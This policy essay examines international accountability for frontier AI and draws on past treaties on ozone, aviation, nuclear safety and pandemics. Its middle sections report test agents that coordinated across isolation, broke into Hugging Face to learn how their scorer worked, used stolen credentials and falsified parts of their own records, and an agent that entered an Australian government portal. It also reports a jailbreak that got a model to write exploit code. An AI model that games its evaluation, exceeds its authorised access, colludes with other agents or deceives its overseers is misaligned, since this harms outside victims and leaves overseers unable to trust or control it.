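Copying the convention's lists of countries would also be a mistake, because they class China as a developing country. China had no binding emissions target under the later Kyoto Protocol, even after it became the largest emitter. It would make more sense to base duties on what a country's developers are doing now, and to review those duties as the frontier advances.

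The principle does not excuse lax deployers. A government might argue that Americans should answer for whatever its hospitals do with an American-built model, but contribution has to be judged separately for each harm. Kenya contributes almost nothing to the danger that a frontier model escapes its developer's control, but a Kenyan lender that lets a model reject applicants without appeal contributes a great deal to the harm those applicants suffer. Lack of money is a better excuse for failing to test a medical chatbot than for letting it prescribe drugs unsupervised, because a ministry can refuse to use an untested system at very little cost. Rich deployers such as Norway or the United Arab Emirates have even less of an excuse.

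### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Because of an error in the test, many had been given impossible tasks. They looked for ways to trick the automated scorer, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

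Several parties helped create the conditions for the attack. The test's designers had accidentally included impossible tasks, and OpenAI used shared software that its makers had not designed to keep users apart. The agents also used stolen credentials. But OpenAI chose the test and the models, and it controlled the environment from which the models escaped. A rule based on control would have assigned OpenAI more of the blame than a rule that divided blame by the number of contributors.

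METR provides good evidence of what the agents did but little about who should have stopped them. OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat were outside METR's remit. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, the company removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators also had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and some of the agents under investigation had learned to falsify parts of their own records.

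Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own tests, according to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI noticed only after somebody had alerted the FBI. A victim with fewer experts might have found the damage but never learned who caused it.

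American states acted faster than any international body could have. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California served its own subpoena in October and sued on 16 November.

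California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relies on two general laws: the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

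Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which is not the same as 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to "single out" the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. This is very close to the excuse that critics of public-goods language fear. OpenAI's claim has some factual basis, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their agents entered outside systems, according to Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files*. A problem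 common across the industry is a good reason to investigate the other companies too, but it doesn't show that OpenAI took reasonable care.

### What could a victim abroad have done?

If a clinic in Zambia had kept a private medical dataset on Hugging Face and the agents had exposed it, the clinic could have sought redress in several ways, each with a serious obstacle. Nobody has reported such a case.

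| Route | What the clinic might gain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Sue OpenAI in Zambia | Compensation | Collecting it from a company with few or no assets there |
| Sue OpenAI in California | Compensation | Legal costs, proof of fault, and usually a loss of at least $5,000 for an anti-hacking claim |
| Sue Hugging Face | Compensation for weak security | Contract terms that limit liability |
| Complain to California's attorney general | Safer testing in future | The state acts for its own public, and penalties go to public funds there |
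| Ask Zambia to make a claim against the United States | Reparation or an apology | Proof that the US government failed in its duty, and its consent to a tribunal |

Suing in California would probably be the best route to compensation, because OpenAI is headquartered there and a court could enforce its own judgment. But the clinic would rely on laws that nobody has tested against an AI developer. Consumer-protection laws offer less help than California's case might suggest. MLex (2026), a legal news service, quotes a law professor who considers them "most flexible" when state attorneys general use them, while some have limits when private individuals do.

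Governments can also sue like any other injured party. The Canadian province of British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). A poorer government might struggle to pay for a long case against one of the world's most valuable companies.

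Australia had good reason to complain. In June, an OpenAI agent entered a government website, the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* reports that OpenAI found out around 11 August but did not tell the agency that runs the portal until 10 September. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the message went to a low-level public inbox. The agency then took four more days to investigate and alert the national cyber authority. OpenAI apologised on 29 September for its slow notification, according to Smalley and Greig's (2026) *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*.

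A prosecution would have been difficult. A lawyer told Information Age that an AI agent has no legal personality, so it can't have intent or knowledge, and a prosecutor would have to prove that the company had them. HeadTopics states that the agent broke no existing law, but no court has decided the point. Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Australia would also have had a weak claim against the United States. The Australian prime minister called the direct effects minor, and the breach took place before the Hugging Face attack made the danger widely known. A victim of a similar attack today would have a stronger claim, because due diligence depends on what a government knows, and American authorities have now had months of warnings. What California's authorities know could also count against the United States, since international law treats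 regional authorities as part of the state.

Some possible victims may not know whom to accuse. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reports that the research lab Transluce found traces of an AI agent trying to obtain Thai drug-enforcement statistics in March. The agent used methods that later appeared in thousands of other requests, but its owner is less certain than in the Australian case. The researchers relied on a web-scanning service's public records, which they warned were incomplete.

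Australia responded by changing its own rules. In October a parliamentary inquiry recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The inquiry also recommended letting companies train new models in Australia only if security agencies get early access to them. OpenAI said it would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a month later the government announced a safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties.

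The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would no longer need to show that anyone intended the harm. British law already uses this approach for companies whose associates pay bribes. Australia can make such demands partly because companies are interested in training models there. Zambia could copy the offence, but would find it much harder to enforce against a company in San Francisco.

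### Existing laws or a new treaty?

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, thinks governments should enforce the laws they already have. It was responding to a call by Finland and Norway in September 2026 for testing before release. The call also asked states to report serious incidents to one another, and asked United Nations members to consider a global body to set binding standards and carry out checks. Kenya, South Africa and Singapore joined the call, but the United States and China did not, according to the Swiss financial site cash.ch.

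Matthias Spielkamp, AlgorithmWatch's director, argued that governments are losing control of the companies, not of the technology. He thought a global treaty would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, but that the European Union and the US government could act now by enforcing European legislation and anti-hacking laws and by making developers liable. He expected prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions to end the companies' irresponsible behaviour quickly.

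California's lawsuit supports his point about speed. It came four months after the attack and relied on laws that predate frontier AI. But the available penalties are far below what he has in mind. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would pay $200,000, and it would take 400,000 violations to reach $1 billion. The total could be much larger if the court counted each misleading statement or affected consumer separately. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the fine.

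Existing law also lets the authorities of a few rich jurisdictions decide whether to enforce it. If California settled its case cheaply, a ministry in Dhaka could do nothing about it. Scholefield and colleagues argue for international agreements because harm could cross borders, states may race each other, and checking compliance requires cooperation, since the chip supply chain is global. They propose a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes could pause the development of very large models if the risks were unacceptable.

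Lawsuits are also a poor defence against the worst accidents. A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of liability stops growing once the damage passes that amount. For such risks, governments need checks before a dangerous test begins. AlgorithmWatch's argument is strongest for harms like the Hugging Face attack, which are serious enough to punish but not catastrophic. Governments can pursue both approaches, since prosecuting a company in Sacramento takes no time away from negotiating a treaty in Geneva.

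### Keeping accountability clear

A shared framework should specify in advance who answers for each task and establish that help from others doesn't reduce a developer's liability. Even if a foreign donor pays for half of a company's safety tests, a victim should be able to claim full compensation from the company. Deployers should answer for the choices they control, such as using a medical chatbot without supervision, even in countries that owe little towards the shared costs.

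The developer's home state should have a duty to supervise and a fixed deadline for making sure that affected governments hear about an incident. In the Australian case, the delay was 30 days from when OpenAI discovered the breach. A limit of 72 hours, which European data protection law uses for telling regulators about data breaches, would be demanding but realistic for a first notice. Each country would need a staffed contact point so that the notice didn't end up in a public inbox.

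Investigators need access to evidence that the company hasn't selected for them. METR has asked for access to all the models involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and searches of training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A framework could make this access compulsory after serious incidents. If a company withheld or destroyed records, a court could presume that it was at fault, so a foreign victim wouldn't have to prove something that only the company can know.

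Victims abroad need a practical way to get compensation. The International Law Commission's 2006 principles on hazardous activities recommend prompt compensation, liability without proof of fault, compulsory insurance where appropriate, and equal access to the courts of the state where the activity took place. An AI agreement could require developers to pay into a common insurance fund before testing dangerous models. If a model harmed a clinic in Zambia, the fund could compensate the clinic first and then recover the money from the developer, so the clinic wouldn't have to sue in California.

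## What do earlier agreements show about sharing safety between unequal states?

Since 1944, safety agreements between states that held a dangerous or valuable technology and states that lacked it have covered at least four fields: aviation, nuclear energy and weapons, the ozone layer, and pandemics. In each field, a few countries made the product and many others lived with the risks. The agreements differed in how they checked compliance, in what a government lost by violating them, and in their results.

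Blomquist and colleagues use some of this history to support starting locally. For example, the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led to safety improvements in the United States before it contributed to international nuclear standards. The ozone case also fits, since the United States banned most ozone-damaging aerosol sprays nine years before there was a treaty. But for national rules to become global, negotiators also had to give the states without the technology a reason to join.

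### Ozone: time, money and a trade ban

In the mid-1980s, companies in the United States, Western Europe and Japan made most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. The American company DuPont supplied about a quarter of the market. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Developing countries used very little of the chemicals, but China and India planned to make refrigerators for hundreds of millions of homes. If those refrigerators had contained CFCs, they could have cancelled out cuts in other countries.

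The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave developing countries more time to phase out CFCs. Under the schedule governments later agreed on, industrial countries had to stop making and using almost all CFCs by 1996, while developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year had until 2010.

Extra time didn't persuade China and India to join the Protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties agreed in 1990 to create a Multilateral Fund. The Fund pays the incremental cost of switching away from the harmful chemicals. If an ordinary refrigerator production line cost $2 million and one without CFCs cost $2.5 million, the Fund would pay $500,000. Donors and recipients each have seven seats on its executive committee, and a vote passes only with a majority in both groups. Industrial countries have since paid in more than $4 billion, which is less than the estimated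 hardware cost of xAI's Colossus supercomputer.

The Protocol also penalized countries that stayed out by restricting their trade with members. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop selling to them in 1993, and they later refused non-members' refrigerators and air conditioners that contained CFCs. A non-member could avoid these limits by proving that it met the same targets. Each new member shrank the market open to the remaining non-members, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined.

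Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their production and trade of ozone-depleting chemicals every year, and a committee of ten parties examines missed targets. The committee usually offers help first, but the parties can also suspend a country's trading rights under the treaty. Scientists can check the reports independently by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one type had been rising for several years, although no government was reporting any production. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal factories.

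The parties have phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty was originally meant to eliminate. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

Few other problems are as easy as cutting CFCs. The United States expected to gain from cutting them even if nobody else did, mainly through fewer skin cancers. This is close to what Olson called a "privileged" group, in which at least one member gains enough to provide the shared benefit alone. DuPont could also make money by selling the replacements. A refrigerator with a different coolant keeps food just as cold, but no developer can sell a frontier model that is equally capable and known to be safe.

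The Fund's method suits some AI safety work quite well, though. A health ministry could work out the cost of testing a chatbot in Swahili before buying it, and a donor could pay that amount and check whether the tests took place. The cost of making a country "ready for AI" would be much harder to work out.

### Aviation: who checks the checkers?

Most countries fly aircraft they can't build. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large airliners, so governments everywhere have to decide whether to trust those aircraft. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the state where the manufacturer designs an aircraft certifies the design. The state that registers the aircraft checks that it remains fit to fly, and the airline's home state supervises the airline. Other states must accept these certificates if they meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United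 Nations agency. A country with no aircraft industry therefore has safety duties, and in return its airlines can fly abroad without a full inspection by every country they visit.

For decades, ICAO set standards without systematically checking whether governments applied them. In 1999 it began compulsory audits. The auditors examine the national aviation authority more than the airlines. They check whether it has the necessary laws, employs qualified inspectors and follows up on the faults they find. On average, states now meet around 70% of the audit's requirements. ICAO can publish a serious failing, but it can't fine a government or ground its airlines.

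Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated whether other countries' aviation authorities meet the safety standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). If a country fails, its airlines can't open new routes to the United States. India failed in January 2014 and got its rating back in April 2015, after hiring more inspectors. Mexico took more than two years to regain its rating, from 2021 to 2023. Kenya earned a passing rating in 2017, and Kenya Airways began flying from Nairobi to New York the following year.

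The FAA bases its ratings on an international standard, which makes them easier to defend than ratings based only on American rules. But the arrangement is unequal, because a poor rating from Kenya would matter little to an American airline. It also depends on the richest authorities doing their own work properly. The FAA had let Boeing's employees carry out much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and other countries relied on the result. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. After the second crash, China grounded the model two days before the United States did.

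The Ethiopian crash also shows a right that would be useful to states without frontier AI. Under ICAO's rules, the country where an accident happens leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft take part. Ethiopian investigators could therefore examine an American aircraft alongside American experts. When an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website, Australia had no comparable right to the company's records.

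Researchers at MIT estimate that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, navigation and training explain much of the drop, and nobody has established how much the audits and ratings added. Still, India fixed its aviation authority in 15 months, which suggests that a government can do this fairly quickly when its own airlines suffer from the delay.

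An AI version could audit national AI authorities, including the American and Chinese ones. If a country failed the audit, its companies might lose access to a large market. That threat would worry a developer in California more than the government of Malawi, which has no AI companies that could lose sales. Malawi would mainly use the audit to document what it needs.

### Nuclear: two very different treaties

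Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster spread across most of Europe, including countries with no reactors. Governments responded in 1994 with the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Countries with civil nuclear power plants remain responsible for the plants' safety, but every three years the parties submit reports and question each other about them. A country without reactors can join and ask its neighbours about theirs, which is more than a non-frontier state can now demand about a frontier model. But the convention provides for no inspections or penalties, so a government can hear other countries' concerns without acting on them.

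After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed amending the convention to require countries to upgrade existing reactors where reasonably possible. The United States and Russia opposed the amendment, and in 2015 the parties instead adopted a legally non-binding declaration with similar aims. Many countries improved their plants after Fukushima, but they might have done so without the convention.

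The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, has much stronger checks. It recognises the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors compare a country's records with the material on site and use seals and cameras to detect tampering. They aim to notice if 8 kilograms of plutonium goes missing, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. If a country breaks the rules, the IAEA can report it to the Security Council.

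In return, the treaty offers access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the five to negotiate disarmament in good faith. These commitments are much weaker than the inspections. IAEA members must contribute to the inspection budget, but the agency's technical help to developing countries depends largely on voluntary contributions. The disarmament promise has no deadline and no inspectors. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, mostly through cuts by Washington and Moscow, but all five states have kept their arsenals. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

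The NPT has limited the spread of nuclear weapons better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa dismantled its own before joining the treaty in 1991. But the treaty has also had serious failures. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, which led the IAEA to seek wider powers. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Pakistan's foreign minister later warned the Security Council about "gatekeeping" in AI, which his country had already rejected for nuclear weapons.

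If governments copied the NPT for AI, they would probably inspect the wrong countries. Nuclear inspectors mainly watch states without weapons, to check that they don't build any. The worst risks from frontier AI come from the states that already build it, and an NPT-style agreement would largely exempt them from inspection. Inspections are worth copying, but they should begin in American and Chinese data centres.

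### Pandemics: COVAX's missing doses

During the COVID-19 pandemic, vaccine production was concentrated in a few countries, and the rest had to buy doses or wait for donations. COVAX, an international partnership launched in April 2020, bought vaccines for richer participants at their own expense and for 92 lower-income economies with donors' money. According to Gavi (2023), the vaccine alliance that did much of the buying, the initial target for the lower-income economies was 950 million free doses by the end of 2021, based on protecting about 20% of their people. COVAX delivered 830 million by then and reached the target in mid-January 2022.

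The first vaccine doses reached lower-income countries only 39 days after rich ones began vaccinating, but deliveries then slowed sharply until August. Rich countries had hoarded vaccines, and exporting countries restricted sales. COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and in April 2021 the Indian government, facing a severe second wave, in effect banned vaccine exports. Hundreds of millions of doses meant for COVAX went to people in India. At the start of 2022, vaccination coverage was still below 10% in 34 of the 92 economies, 28 of them in Africa, partly because some health services couldn't handle large deliveries that arrived late.

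COVAX still prevented an estimated 2.7 million deaths in lower-income economies by the end of 2022, according to modelling it commissioned from Imperial College London. By the time the programme closed in December 2023, 57% of people in these economies had received two doses, compared with 67% worldwide, according to Gavi (2023). Although these figures come from an organisation describing its own work, they suggest that COVAX was not a simple failure. It had money and an efficient way to distribute vaccines, but it could not force governments to allow vaccine exports.

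The same could happen with AI. If an American company promised a Kenyan hospital access to its best medical model, and the US government then banned exports of that model during a crisis, the company would have to obey, because a contract with a developer doesn't bind the developer's government. India's decision also suggests that a supplier in the global South isn't necessarily more reliable than one in the North.

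### Virus samples for vaccines

An influenza agreement had already tried to guarantee supplies in advance. To make a vaccine against a new strain, companies need samples of the virus, which often appears first in countries that can't make vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu because it expected companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* describes how developing countries then asked for a binding agreement to exchange samples for benefits, while rich countries resisted any obligation. When swine flu broke out in 2009, affected countries shared their samples without conditions, which removed much of their bargaining power.

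In 2011, governments agreed on the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework, which requires a company that receives samples from the laboratory network of the World Health Organization (WHO) to sign a binding contract. As *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* explains, vaccine makers typically agree to donate at least 10% of their production during a pandemic to WHO, or to reserve at least that share for it at affordable prices. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports more than 100 contracts, which secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. Companies have also paid $350 million towards preparedness, and 86 countries have received support.

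The money and support are real, but no influenza pandemic has yet tested the promise of vaccines. Health Policy Watch's *WHA Strengthens Benefit Sharing System For Pandemic Flu Vaccine Development* points out that companies also have a lot of freedom to choose what they give. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* reports doubts about whether WHO bargains as strongly for developing countries as they had hoped.

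A technical gap in the Framework may matter even more. According to *Navigating the policy landscape*, its definition of biological materials leaves out genetic sequence data, so when laboratories send a virus's sequence as a computer file, the file doesn't follow the same route as a physical sample. A company that can design a vaccine from the file may never need a sample, and so may never have to sign a contract.

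### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

In May 2025 WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement that would extend the exchange beyond influenza and include sequence data. The treaty's text ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025) sets a target for participating manufacturers to provide WHO with 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they make during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least half of that share and reserve the rest for WHO at affordable prices. If participating companies made 5 billion doses in a year, WHO would get 1 billion, at least 500 million of them free. If the makers of half those doses refused to take part, WHO would get only 500 million, including the free ones.

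The promises about technology are much looser. Governments are to promote its transfer "as mutually agreed" and support poorer countries' manufacturers "subject to available resources". On export bans, they only recognise that emergency trade measures should be targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary, terms India could have used to describe its 2021 ban.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement isn't in force. Its negotiators left the details of sharing pathogens and benefits to an annex, and countries can't sign the agreement until the annex is finished. At least 60 countries must then join, which could take years (Greenup and Morich, 2025, *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*). Governments missed their first deadline for the annex, the World Health Assembly of May 2026, and WHO (2026) announced that they needed up to another year.

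States disagree mainly about enforcement. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly all the regional groups that spoke at the September 2026 talks wanted standard contracts with manufacturers. African countries want companies to sign before the companies can see the data. Pakistan, speaking for the Eastern Mediterranean region, rejected "voluntary contributions or goodwill assistance" as a replacement for contracts. The European Union opposes such contracts and calls the approach "transactional". Indonesia replied that there is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to.

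The next round ended on 13 November without a finished annex, but with what negotiators called significant progress, including on how to share benefits within a legally binding system. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that they will meet again in January, February and March 2027. They hope to finish in time for the Assembly in May, two years after it adopted the main agreement. Meanwhile, an Ebola epidemic, mostly in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had killed nearly 5,000 people by early November, according to NDTV's *Ebola Reminder Of Urgent Need To Finish Pandemic Treaty* (2026).

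Developing countries have good reason to hold out for contracts. They would have to share dangerous pathogens within days, while the vaccines might come months later, when every government wanted them. AI agreements could have the same timing problem. If a country handed over its test data or admitted inspectors now in return for access to future models, it would have little leverage when the models arrived. It would be safer to exchange cooperation and access in stages, or to let the country stop cooperating if the other side didn't deliver.

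### What worked, and why

Governments kept their commitments best when breaking them meant losing something specific. A country outside the Montreal Protocol lost customers for its refrigerators, and one that failed the FAA's review could not add routes to American cities. Either country could regain its access by meeting a published standard. The Convention on Nuclear Safety has no such penalty, and its members could reject a stronger rule and lose little.

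Money helped most when it paid for a defined task. The Multilateral Fund could check that a factory had stopped using CFCs, and rich countries kept paying partly because they benefited each time a factory switched. But COVAX shows that money isn't enough when governments refuse to sell, so poor countries need a right to part of the supply, agreed before a crisis begins.

Audits alone didn't correct the weaknesses they found. After more than 25 years of ICAO audits, the average state still falls about 30% short of the requirements. Some of these states probably lack the money and staff to do better, so a trade penalty alone would punish them without making anyone safer. The ozone agreement avoided this problem by offering help before sanctions.

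Vague promises to share benefits have the worst record. The nuclear powers had no deadline for disarming, and rich countries could endorse fair access to vaccines and still buy more doses than they needed. In both cases, the states with the technology decided how much to give, even though the states without it had precise duties or urgent needs.

Four cases are too few to prove which feature caused success. The ozone agreement combined extra time, money and trade limits with a cheap substitute, and it might have failed if any one of these had been missing. Trade penalties also work only if the states imposing them have a large market, so the states best able to use them are often the ones that least need protection.

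### How well do these cases fit AI?

The table compares the technologies on five conditions that make an agreement easier. The entries are judgements.

| Condition | CFCs | Airliners | Nuclear weapons | Pandemic vaccines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Slow technical change | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hard to copy | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only while the model stays secret |
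| Little military value | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ready substitute | Yes | No | No | No | No |

An AI agreement's main advantage over earlier ones is that few producers make the goods it would need to control. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each of the specialised goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Exporters could therefore refuse advanced chips to countries that don't supervise their developers, much as the Montreal Protocol's members refused to trade in CFCs with non-members. Belfield warns that refusing chips would be less useful if developers could train frontier models with much less computing power or across many sites.

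Progress of that kind is already a problem for fixed rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train now would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. An agreement that initially covered three companies might have to cover hundreds within a few years. Older models could also become less dangerous as defences improve, but governments can't count on that.

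Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the schedule for chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds every member without a new round of ratification. An AI agreement could use the same method to update its tests and computing-power thresholds. Otherwise it might end up like the Pandemic Agreement, which took more than three years to negotiate and still lacks its most important annex. Frontier states might hesitate to let a majority of other countries tighten their duties, but a rule like the Multilateral Fund's, which requires a majority in both groups of states, could reassure them.

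Copying is harder to deal with, because open-weight models largely escape rules on chips and market access, just as the influenza contracts don't cover a company that works from a file of the virus's genetic sequence. Governments would have to set conditions before a developer releases a model, because they can't recall every copy afterwards. Compliance is also difficult to check. Inspectors can detect a banned gas in the air, but they can't tell from a data centre's electricity use whether it is training a dangerous model or recommending films.

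AI's military value may be the greatest obstacle to a similar agreement. The earlier agreements mostly left armed forces alone. The Chicago Convention doesn't apply to military aircraft, the Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only civil power plants, and the NPT let five states keep their nuclear weapons. Governments could make these exceptions because a warship's reactor and a power station are separate machines, but the same AI model can help both a hospital and an army. A military exemption could therefore free a developer's strongest model from all testing, while without one, rival powers would have to let outsiders examine systems their armed forces depend on.

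## Who can get the strongest models, computing power and the means to test them?

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two AI models that Anthropic, a private company in San Francisco, had just released. The United States normally uses these controls for weapons, chips and other sensitive goods. Anthropic had built both models on the same underlying model. The public lost access to Fable for nearly three weeks. Governments that had hoped to use Mythos to find flaws in their own networks learned that the United States could cut off their access in a single evening.

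### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations and block requests that could help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Anthropic's strongest models to find and repair software flaws. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the project earlier that month, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). India had joined a few weeks before, and Anthropic had just offered access to the European Union.

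On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

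The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reports that the administration also feared military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse such models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that officials thought one recipient of Mythos, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications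 company, was too close to China.

The Amazon report was weak evidence of an emergency. Anthropic found that every other model it tried could write the same exploit code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get elsewhere. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but by its account, researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

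On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign staff. Every other organisation still needed a licence. Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer for Mythos because Anthropic was still working out with the government which of them could have it.

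Anthropic accepted several conditions. In a letter that The Indian Express (2026) quotes from Reuters, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards and releases for future models. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power to help them. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Those interruptions affect users everywhere, but Anthropic made its promises about testing and information only to the US government. They gave no other government a right to test the models or to be warned before access ends.

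### Reactions in Europe, India and the Gulf

The European Commission warned that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". She also wanted the EU to reduce its dependence on foreign technology more quickly.

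Cooperation with Washington in other areas did not protect Europe's access. While the controls were in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). On 1 July a Commission spokesperson still hoped to get Mythos, and said the EU had access to an OpenAI security model in the meantime. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, says the end of the order restored Europe's access that day, but that date seems too early given the spokesperson's remarks.

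A senior Indian official told Das and Aryan (2026), in *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*, that India would raise the curbs through diplomatic channels. The government also began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative* reports that India is the second-largest market for Anthropic's chatbot after the United States, with 5.8% of its use. But the decision was the US Commerce Department's, not Anthropic's, and the official could add only that the company would lose revenue.

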